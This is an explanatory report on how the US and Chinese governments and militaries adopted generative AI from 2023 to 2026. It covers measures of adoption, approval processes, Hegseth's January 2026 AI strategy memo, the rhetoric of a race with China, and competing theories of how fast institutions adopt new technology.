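# Government and military AI deployment under US–China rivalry, 2023 to 2026

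## What counts as deployment, and where both governments stood in 2023

Since 2023, the US and Chinese governments have been bringing generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, into their offices and armed forces. Its best-known form is the chatbot, which runs on a large language model, a system that learns to produce language from very large amounts of text. Over the same period, officials in both countries have described AI as a contest their side must win quickly, and it is natural to assume that this rivalry speeds up adoption.

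Showing that US–China rivalry sped up government and military adoption of AI requires evidence that adoption became faster and that rivalry was the cause. Anyone can measure the speed of adoption by counting the same thing each time. Establishing the cause requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what adoption would have looked like without the rivalry. For example, in December 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War) offered its staff a commercial chatbot at work. The counterfactual would estimate whether a supply clerk there would have waited longer for it if China had not been a rival, and whether a Chinese staff officer or city government clerk would have waited longer for a similar tool if the United States had not been one.

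### Four stages of deployment

*Access* means that staff are allowed to log in to a tool, and *use* means that they have done so. *Regular use* means that they work with it most days, and *operational use* means that they rely on it in missions or official decisions.

If an agency gives all 10,000 of its staff access to a chatbot, 5,000 might try it, about 1,500 might use it most days, and 200 might rely on it when deciding benefit claims. The agency could then correctly report adoption as 100%, 50%, 15% or 2%, depending on which group is counted. A comparison between two countries is misleading if one figure counts people with access and the other counts people who use the tool to help make decisions.

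A tool can be in operational use without being in regular use. An officer might consult a planning program only once a month, before an exercise, so a low rate of daily use does not prove that a tool is unimportant.

Published figures rarely cover all four stages. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), a senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used its chatbot website, GenAI.mil. He said that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. By these figures, about 57% of personnel had reached the stage of use and about 17% had reached regular use. Mazol gave no figure for operational use.

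US civilian agencies instead keep public inventories of AI "use cases", meaning purposes for which they use AI or plan to. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 11 agencies. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reported 282 generative AI use cases for 2024, but 84 were only a documented need and another 75 were still being purchased or developed. More than half therefore did not yet count as deployment at any of the four stages. The Pentagon is exempt from the public inventories, so there is no military equivalent of even this rough count.

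### Deployment lag depends on where the clock starts

Deployment lag is the time from a stated starting event to the day government staff can use the tool. The choice of starting event can change the result severalfold. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. According to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the Pentagon added a version of it to GenAI.mil in August 2026, alongside Google's Gemini, which had been there since the site opened in December 2025. The lag is 45 months if counted from ChatGPT's public release, but under nine if counted from the site's opening. Counting from the release of the particular model inside the 2026 version, which did not exist in 2022, would give a third figure.

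No single measure of lag suits every purpose. The lag from public release measures how far government staff trail ordinary users, while the lag from contract award measures how quickly the bureaucracy moves once it has decided to buy. Rivalry might shorten the first without shortening the second, if officials sign contracts sooner but security approval takes as long as before. The lag from contract award could even grow if a company signs before its product is ready for a government network.

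The end of the interval needs the same care, because an agreement to deploy AI can mark its start but not its end. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The announcements gave no date for when staff could use it, and some of the companies had yet to settle the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

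### Who buys and who approves

No single office buys AI for the Pentagon. The department set up its central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), in June 2022 to bring its scattered AI work together, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOD Devotes Resources to Responsible Adoption of Generative AI* (2023). The Department of Defense's August 2023 memorandum, *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), made the research and engineering office responsible for technology strategy and prototypes, the acquisition office for overseeing how the department buys, and the chief information officer for networks and cybersecurity. The Army, Navy and Air Force also build and buy their own tools.

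Civilian agencies mostly choose their own products. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, writes the rules and collects the inventories. A shared programme called FedRAMP reviews the security of commercial cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to do a full review itself. But officials at NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, told GAO that waiting for FedRAMP authorizations had delayed their purchases of generative AI.

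In China, the first division is between party and state. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission and has its own purchasing system. It buys partly through published tenders, or requests for bids, which show what a buyer wants but not what was delivered. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans and directs the ministries. Provincial, city and county governments buy and run much of the software that civil servants use, so a national target can lead to quick purchases in one city and none in another.

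### Authority to operate and Impact Levels

A senior official must approve software before it may run on a US government network. This approval is usually called an authority to operate. *Authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a management decision to let the system run and explicitly accept the risk to the agency, to individuals and to the country. The official who signs is answerable for a leak and probably gains little if a tool arrives early, which gives a cautious official a reason to wait.

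The Pentagon adds a step for commercial cloud services, where most chatbots run. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), its IT agency, first examines the service and may grant a provisional authorization. The authorization covers a particular service, not the company that sells it, as Rice (2018) explained in *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a set of DISA briefing slides. The unit that wants the service must then obtain its own authority to operate for each application it runs there, though it can reuse the evidence from the first review.

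The type of data determines how demanding the review is. The Pentagon sorts cloud systems by Impact Level, a scale that combines the information's sensitivity with the harm that would follow if someone stole it, altered it or cut off access. The definitions below come from DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), and some of the detail on connections comes from Rice.

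| Impact Level | Data | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data without special controls | Ordinary internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information: sensitive, but not secret | The Pentagon's unclassified network, through a guarded access point |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | As level 4, on equipment physically separate from non-federal customers |
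| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Government-only clouds that stand alone or connect to secret networks |

DISA folded the former Levels 1 and 3 into the levels above them. The guide does not cover anything above Secret. Announcements about the most highly classified systems use the term "Impact Level 7", which is only semi-official.

An AI developer therefore cannot meet these requirements by offering a login to its public website. From level 4 upward, administrators must be US citizens, nationals or other US persons, and at levels 5 and 6 the service must run on separate infrastructure. Approval at one level does not extend to the next, so one model can have several deployment dates within the same department, perhaps years apart.

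By late 2024 the Pentagon's own reviewers thought the approval process was too slow. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), which summarized a 16-month study of generative AI, concluded that security concerns were changing faster than the older approval procedures could follow. It recommended department-wide approvals so that one command would not have to repeat another's work. A shortage of computing power also slowed even the most advanced pilots, and faster approvals would not have fixed it.

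### The position in 2023

Many US agencies first responded to ChatGPT by blocking or banning it. FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?*, a survey of the larger civilian agencies, recorded temporary blocks at the Department of Energy and the Social Security Administration. The Environmental Protection Agency barred staff from using generative AI while it reviewed legal and security questions. The Department of Agriculture rated ChatGPT's risk as "high" in March 2023 and prohibited official use that October.

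Other agencies allowed generative AI under certain conditions. The Department of Homeland Security allowed four commercial tools, including ChatGPT, for staff who obtained approval and used only public information. NASA was testing the technology in a closed environment. At the end of October, President Biden issued an executive order that discouraged outright bans and directed agencies to limit access where necessary. The 11 agencies that GAO examined listed 571 AI use cases for 2023, of which 32 involved generative AI. Four of the 11 listed no generative AI use cases.

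The Pentagon's CDAO also ran trials of five large language models in the summer of 2023, including Scale AI's Donovan, to see whether they could help plan responses to a conflict or find internal information faster, according to OODA Loop's summary of a Bloomberg report. That summer the Navy began using a chatbot called Amelia to answer routine IT questions, as heise online noted in *NIPRGPT*. In August the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, created Task Force Lima to study generative AI across the department. Weeks later the Space Force told its members to pause their use of web-based generative AI tools with government data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Space Force Pauses Generative AI Based on Security Concerns* (2023).

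Hicks's memorandum cites the growing popularity and capability of language models "around the globe", and their risks, but does not mention China. This is only weak evidence about motive, since officials may still have had China in mind. The CDAO's AI adoption strategy, which followed in November, gave military advantage as its purpose. The Department of the Air Force summarises the strategy's goal as rapid, well-informed decisions for "enduring decision advantage".

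The Army and the Air Force each built a chatbot, but neither was in general use at the end of 2023. The Army began work on CamoGPT in the fall of 2023 and first deployed it in the spring of 2024, as Comanse (2025) recounted in *Army Intelligence*. Its developers hosted openly published models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training their own. The Air Force announced NIPRGPT, a chatbot for its unclassified network, in June 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. An official quoted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* called it a bridge for staff while larger commercial tools were "navigating our intense security parameters". So the department built these chatbots partly because its own approvals took so long.

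China's government first controlled the public's access to generative AI. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other central bodies issued interim rules for generative AI services offered to the public (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). Companies could run only small public tests until they had submitted a security assessment and received clearance for a mass-market launch. At the end of August, nine months after ChatGPT's release, Baidu, SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu opened their chatbots to everyone. A Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *China's Baidu, others make ChatGPT-like bots publicly available* (2023), linked the approvals to competition with the United States and reported that products for businesses needed no prior approval.

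Licensing is therefore weak evidence of whether the government used a tool. A ministry had not necessarily adopted a chatbot that was cleared for public use, and the rules did not target tools that an organisation ran only for its own staff. There seems to be no count for Chinese government offices in 2023 like the GAO's 32.

Rivalry plainly drove policy on computer chips in these years. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. One stated aim was to keep China from improving the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making", according to the press release quoted in Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). The department tightened the rules a year later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions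 on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) again cited Chinese military modernization. Washington has since relaxed part of this policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

The US chip restrictions were meant to slow China's AI development, not to supply American officials with AI tools. They were already in force when some US agencies blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Rivalry on that scale was evidently not enough by itself to make US offices adopt AI quickly.

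### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2023

- 7 October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- May 2023: The Environmental Protection Agency bars its staff from generative AI tools.
- 10 July 2023: Seven Chinese regulators issue interim rules for public generative AI services.
- 10 August 2023: The Pentagon creates Task Force Lima.
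- 31 August 2023: Baidu and three other Chinese companies open approved chatbots to the public.
- 29 September 2023: The Space Force pauses the use of web-based generative AI with government data.
- 17 October 2023: The United States tightens its chip controls.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs the executive order that discourages outright bans in federal agencies.
- 2 November 2023: The Pentagon publishes its data, analytics and AI adoption strategy.

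## The view that rivalry with China is speeding adoption

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said at the National Defense University in October 2024 that the United States had to deploy AI in national security faster than its rivals. He argued that American companies led in building the technology, but that the country could still have "the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field" if a competitor deployed its own models sooner (Sullivan, 2024).

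Officials under President Trump have continued to make this argument. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, written soon after the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, argues that adoption "will determine whether the United States or China's military wins" the AI race.

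All of these statements are about what the United States must do. The view that rivalry is speeding adoption adds the claim that officials who believe them change rules and budgets, and that staff therefore get AI tools sooner than they would have without a Chinese competitor. This causal claim does not follow from the rhetoric. The Council on Foreign Relations article itself criticizes the Pentagon for being unable to scale up impressive pilots nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

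### From threat to adoption

The mechanism starts with a perceived threat. In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, told a House subcommittee that by experts' estimates the Chinese state had invested $150–300 billion in the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI "in recent decades". He compared this with tens of billions in coordinated federal investment. The comparison makes the United States look further behind than it is because it leaves out private spending on AI infrastructure, which the same testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), put at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone. But even an exaggerated threat could speed adoption, because the mechanism depends on what leaders believe.

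The threat then gives officials a stronger reason not to delay. Suppose that three more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 2%. If waiting means only three more months of slower paperwork, a careful official will wait. If the official's superiors think that three months could decide a war, they will probably say to go ahead.

Leaders also accept more risk and try to make their subordinates accept it. Officials who approve software have an incentive to wait, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to reverse in a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters on 12 January 2026. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said obstacles to data sharing, security approval, testing and contracting now counted as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". An official who delayed a chatbot's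 approval would then have to answer for the delay.

Leaders also waive rules and move money. Stanley testified that since July 2025 CDAO had cut the time to award one flexible type of contract "from years to as little as 45 days", but he gave no average. The largest sum is for autonomous weapons. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), citing Military Times, reports that the administration asked Congress to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion for fiscal year 2027.

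GenAI.mil opened 54 days after the order to launch it, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. Michael said in June 2026 that the Pentagon had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million. Before the launch, he said, "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

There is some evidence for each step, but much less for the links between them. Michael, for example, said that staff had not known where to find AI tools or what they could use them for, and that they started using them once the department simply offered them. His account supports the idea that waiving rules leads to adoption, but it does not show whether China was the reason for waiving them. A department with no rival could have fixed the same problem in the same way.

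Staffing figures for the Pentagon's responsible-AI office are similarly ambiguous. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a GAO finding that the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026. Leaders who had decided to accept more risk might well leave such posts empty, but slow hiring would have the same result.

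People who agree about the threat can still disagree about how to speed adoption. Sullivan thought that safety rules would help. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, and officials who doubt that a system is reliable will be slower to try it. He compared such rules to safety standards on the early railways, which let trains run faster. By his reasoning, a government that feels threatened should write clear rules quickly, whereas Hegseth's response was to remove rules.

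### Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026

The clearest policy statement of this view is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In it, the department set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth issued two companion memos the same day, one to reorganize the Pentagon's main data platform and one to put a single chief technology officer in charge of innovation, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

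Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He also used the phrase "AI arms race", though only in a passage about system architecture. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) objects that Hegseth assumed the race existed without arguing for it. Singh adds that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead, and that the companies profit from the answer.

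The memo never names China. Hegseth referred to "adversaries" and "the enemy", and he attributed the pace of the race to commercial innovation in America's private sector. This weakens the memo as evidence that China drove the change, but it does not settle the question, because the memo has a classified annex and Stanley later told Congress that the strategy served the aim of "deterring China in the Indo-Pacific", along with defending the homeland, strengthening alliances and building up the defense industry.

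Most of the orders have dates attached:

| Order | Due |
|---|---|
| Each service, regional or functional command, and agency picks at least three more AI projects to speed up | 30 days (8 February 2026) |
| The services and other components give CDAO their catalogues of data | 30 days (8 February) |
| Components submit plans for hiring and training AI staff | 60 days (10 March) |
| CDAO sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 90 days (9 April) |
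| Contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" terms | 180 days (8 July) |
| Users give the first demonstrations of seven "pace-setting projects" | Six months (9 July) |
| The newest commercial models reach the forces | 30 days after each public release |

Hegseth drew most on the idea of a race when he told leaders to treat the danger of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, *alignment* means getting a system to behave as its developers and users intend, but in an office memo it could also mean agreement between departments. Hegseth did not define the word, so he may have been telling commanders to field models that might behave in unintended ways, or to start before every office had agreed. He did not estimate the risk of moving too slowly or of imperfect alignment, or say what level of danger should make a commander stop.

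Hegseth told CDAO to arrange with AI companies for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for future purchases, so a company that is slow to prepare its models for government networks should lose business. The target does not specify which networks count, so a company could meet it for unclassified work and miss it by months for secret work.

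**The Barrier Removal Board.** Michael's office was to set up a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. It would refer other obstacles upward for immediate decision. Much of the detail of testing, security approval and contracting is the department's own policy, so the board could waive it. Hegseth also wanted offices to accept one another's authorities to operate. He presented this as a wartime measure, but CDAO's Task Force Lima had recommended something close to it in 2024.

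**"Any lawful use".** AI companies publish policies that forbid certain uses of their models, and Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Holland & Knight warned contractors that this demand would conflict with common commercial safeguards. According to the Fudan University article, in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a "supply-chain risk" and restricted its technology in military contracts after the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic was not among the eight companies in the classified-network agreements that followed in May. By demanding fewer restrictions, the Pentagon lost a supplier whose model had reportedly already supported a US operation in Venezuela, so a policy meant to speed up adoption may have slowed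 it in this case.

Three of the seven projects concern combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting, Agent Network uses AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for battle management, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant applies AI to deterrence. The other two, for office work, are GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, a guide to building agents safely and quickly.

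Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress monthly to the deputy secretary. The six-month deadline was for a first demonstration by the intended users, which falls well short of operational use. CDAO was also to rank other AI projects by speed and impact, and exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would face a budget review.

Future funding was to depend mainly on how heavily staff used each system and how much it helped their missions. Usage is much easier to measure than effect on a mission, so program offices have a reason to push for more log-ins. Published adoption figures could therefore rise faster than actual adoption.

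The orders reached lower levels of the hierarchy. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites the Pentagon's AI strategy as one source of its authority. In the Air Force document, Secretary Troy Meink told every leader in his department "to dismantle barriers" and called success "not optional."

The memo came too late to explain some of the best evidence of acceleration. GenAI.mil had opened a month earlier, and Stanley dated the shorter contract times from July 2025. A supporter of the rivalry view can plausibly reply that the memo reflected a change of attitude that had begun in 2025. But then the evidence for the view has to come from that year, and the memo's wording matters less than its admirers and critics suppose.

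### How the language of a race grew in Washington

In November 2023, the Pentagon was already presenting its new AI strategy as a way to "accelerate the adoption" of AI and keep "decision superiority on the battlefield" (*DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy*).

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much bolder forecast in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected competition with China to draw the national security state into AI development. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. That deadline has not passed, but so far the Pentagon has signed contracts with private developers and has not taken over any of them.

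President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 24 October 2024, was more cautious. It warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it acted with "responsible speed". Biden ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to buy AI and approve it for national security systems more quickly, while keeping checks on safety and civil liberties. A working group had 210 days to recommend changes to the purchasing rules, a deadline that fell four months after Biden left office.

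Less than a month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, called for an AI program like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The leading proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by MeriTalk. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as capabilities beyond anything China had created. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI systems to the Pentagon.

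The commission and Aschenbrenner were writing about who would build the most powerful AI first, while Sullivan was writing about who would use it first. A government could spend heavily on a secret AGI laboratory and still take years to give its supply clerks a chatbot. Calls for a Manhattan Project are therefore weaker evidence about adoption than they seem.

Both parties shared the concern about China. Before leaving office in January 2025, Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to go "a lot further, a lot faster" on military AI (DefenseScoop, 2025). The following month, Axios (2025) found a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China. By September 2026, Stanley was using the language of nuclear arms control. Asked about calls to slow AI development, he said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026). In November, the Pentagon changed the name of his organization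 from CDAO to the Super Intelligence Office (Soldier Systems, 2026).

Senior officials described China as an urgent competitor in both 2024 and 2026, and this continuity is a problem for the view. The biggest change between those years was in how much risk officials would accept, and a new administration that generally disliked regulation might have accepted more anyway. Supporters could answer that the threat grew, for instance when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Settling this would require knowing whether the changes began after such events or after the inauguration, which took place in the same month as DeepSeek's release.

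### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the contest

Chinese official texts also present AI as a matter of international competition, and did so before ChatGPT existed. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI called the technology a new focus of that competition and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. At the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. The PLA uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for warfare in which AI supports or automates sensing, decisions and action.

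When they address foreign audiences, Chinese leaders reject the idea of a race that one country wins. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and urges countries, especially major powers, to be prudent about military uses. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a new international organization for cooperation. This language suits China's interests, since China has limited access to the best chips and wants those limits lifted. It is a poor guide to how fast the PLA is buying AI, as talk of an "arms race" is to the Pentagon's pace.

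Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the American push for speed mainly as a problem of control. In their June 2026 article, they link the push to a wish to copy Silicon Valley's habit of releasing products quickly and improving them later. They worry about who will be responsible if a model helps choose a wrong target, and they recommend rules that neither the companies nor the military could set alone.

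The Chinese texts only partly support the view that rivalry is speeding adoption in both countries. The 2017 plan shows that leaders in Beijing felt the competition early, but it was also a plan for economic growth. A city government that buys a chatbot under a national AI plan may be thinking mostly about local industry.

### Testable predictions

If rivalry speeds up adoption, deployment lags should shorten as the perceived threat grows. Hegseth's 30-day target provides a convenient way to measure the lag, as the number of days from a model's public release to its arrival on a given military network. A shorter lag alone would not show that rivalry was the cause. Hospitals and banks also handle sensitive data under strict rules, but they don't compete with China's military. If their lags shrank just as quickly, better products would be the simpler explanation.

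If rivalry with China is speeding adoption, budgets should also grow, and faster for AI than for other technology. The requested increase for the autonomous warfare group was more than 240-fold. But it was a request to Congress, and Stanley based the case for cheap drones on Ukraine, where armies use up millions of them a year.

The view's most useful prediction is that adoption should be faster in the armed forces than in civilian agencies, faster in the US command responsible for the Pacific than in the one for Africa, and faster in the United States and China than in rich countries outside the rivalry. Stanley's testimony offers limited support. The Pacific command helps to lead two of the seven projects, but his most striking figures came from the war with Iran, when the number of people using Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting and command system, rose fourfold. Several of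 his other examples were tools developed with the European command, some to manage aid to Ukraine.

A war may therefore speed up adoption more than a long rivalry without fighting. Supporters of the rivalry view could say that the Pentagon prepares for China and then uses the tools it has in whichever war comes first. If so, the tools should have appeared in Pacific exercises and budgets before they appeared in the Middle East.

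## The views that institutions or other causes set the pace

Two groups of writers doubt that rivalry with China explains how fast governments adopt AI. One group thinks large organizations absorb new technology slowly whatever their leaders say. The other accepts that adoption sped up but credits better products, low prices, habits staff brought from home, domestic politics and competition among AI companies. Proof that adoption was fast would therefore count against the first group's view, but it wouldn't show that rivalry with China caused it.

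### Invention, products and use

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as electricity and the internet did, with large effects that take decades to arrive.

They distinguish four things that people often confuse. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is building products that use those methods. Adoption is a person, team or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may require organizations to change their structure and countries to change their laws. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models speeds up product delivery, but it doesn't oblige any headquarters to change how it makes decisions.

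Electric power is the main historical example for the view that institutions set the pace. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, it made little difference to productivity. Factories gained much from it only after their owners had redesigned the buildings around production lines, hired differently and given workers more autonomy. The same may be true of chatbots in military staff work. If a chatbot drafts a staff officer's weekly report in ten minutes but six people must still sign it, the decision that depends on the report comes hardly any sooner.

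Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

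In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor saw no straightforward reason to expect an arms race between countries in civilian AI, because a country that deploys unsafe systems suffers most of the accidents itself. They compared this to nuclear technology, where states raced to build weapons but not power stations. They thought talk of a US–China race was mostly about developing models, and they had seen no "corresponding rush to adopt AI haphazardly".

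That observation is from eight months before GenAI.mil opened, and Hegseth's order to put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment" looks much like the rush they had not seen. But the order would not refute them, because they left military AI out of their analysis, citing its secrecy and "unique dynamics". Their theory therefore covers civilian agencies, such as a benefits office, and applying it to an army requires a further argument.

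In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues that armed forces are an exception to this pattern. A small advantage can decide a battle, so commanders prepare for the worst case and have reason to adopt AI early. Much of the harm from failure also falls on people outside the military. Taxpayers pay for abandoned projects, and civilians die when an army picks the wrong target, whereas a company with a faulty hiring tool faces lawsuits. Secrecy hides many of the errors that would force a civilian organization to slow down.

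He illustrates the point about costs with contracts, each worth up to $200 million, that CDAO signed in mid-2025 with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The department bought competing products instead of choosing one, which few businesses could afford to do.

His best examples of speed, however, come from two countries that were at war and not competing with China. With AI tools, Israel's army went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, and Ukraine invites foreign companies to test their weapons at the front. The secrecy he describes also makes it hard to confirm his claim that military AI is "in a full sprint", because outsiders seldom hear about classified projects that stall. His statement that the Pentagon has deployed AI tools "to millions of personnel" counts everyone with access, whether or not they use the tools.

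### Deployment and diffusion

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters who expect much faster change disputed six of the essay's claims, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied to their critics in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that "deployment is not diffusion", and that diffusion depends on how many people use a tool, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

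The two authors accept that companies can now release a new capability to users almost at once, but they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. They suggest it feels much faster because people must keep deciding whether to use each new tool, whereas the price of a computer once delayed that decision for years.

Their figure for "thinking" models can also be read differently. They report that use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the right kind of model automatically. OpenAI had removed a menu that few people used, so use could rise without millions of people retraining or reorganizing. Some of what looks like institutional inertia may therefore be poor product design, which a developer can fix in one release.

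In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) qualified their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay. Writing about misuse such as cyberattacks, they noted that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. Armies are also attackers, but they are among the largest organizations in any country, so the exception probably applies more to a small drone unit than to a general staff.

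Even forecasters who expected very rapid AI progress thought the Pentagon would be slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2027. In the scenario, the Pentagon quietly begins contracting directly with the leading AI company in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and purchasing rules slow integration. The Pentagon actually signed contracts with four leading developers more than a year earlier, so the forecasters were too pessimistic about the bureaucracy, at least on contracting.

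### What limits adoption in armed forces

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, developed a theory of military adoption before the current AI boom. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his book of that name, the central idea is that a state that wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit.

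Horowitz (2018) applied this "adoption-capacity theory" to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He writes that the financial side depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. The organizational side depends on whether adoption would disrupt what a force regards as its main task, and whether it would lower the standing of powerful groups such as fighter pilots.

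His example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but British admirals were the best in the world at using battleships and at first saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which changed naval warfare. Britain had the invention and a strong motive to stay ahead, but its success with battleships made it harder to use carriers well.

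Horowitz's theory implies that some kinds of military AI will spread faster than others. An office chatbot should spread quickly because it is cheap, commercially available and no threat to pilots' careers. Drone swarms that replace crewed aircraft should meet far more resistance. If fear of China determined how fast the military adopted AI, the order might well be reversed, and the weapons and planning tools that would matter most in a war over Taiwan would be adopted fastest.

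Horowitz also thought that if commercial companies kept leading in AI, military uses would spread rapidly to many countries and early adopters would soon lose their advantage. He allowed that the important military uses might instead have no civilian equivalent, in which case the first to build them would gain more. In a later article, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he judged that limited advantages were more likely in most areas. An official who agreed would have less reason to treat a three-month delay as a danger.

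Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at military spending. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that US and Chinese military spending on AI was too low to qualify as an arms race, though the rivalry might meet other parts of the usual definition. He later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI was roughly 1% of the US defense budget, and that the two countries were in an "adoption competition" that the side with the better organizational culture would win.

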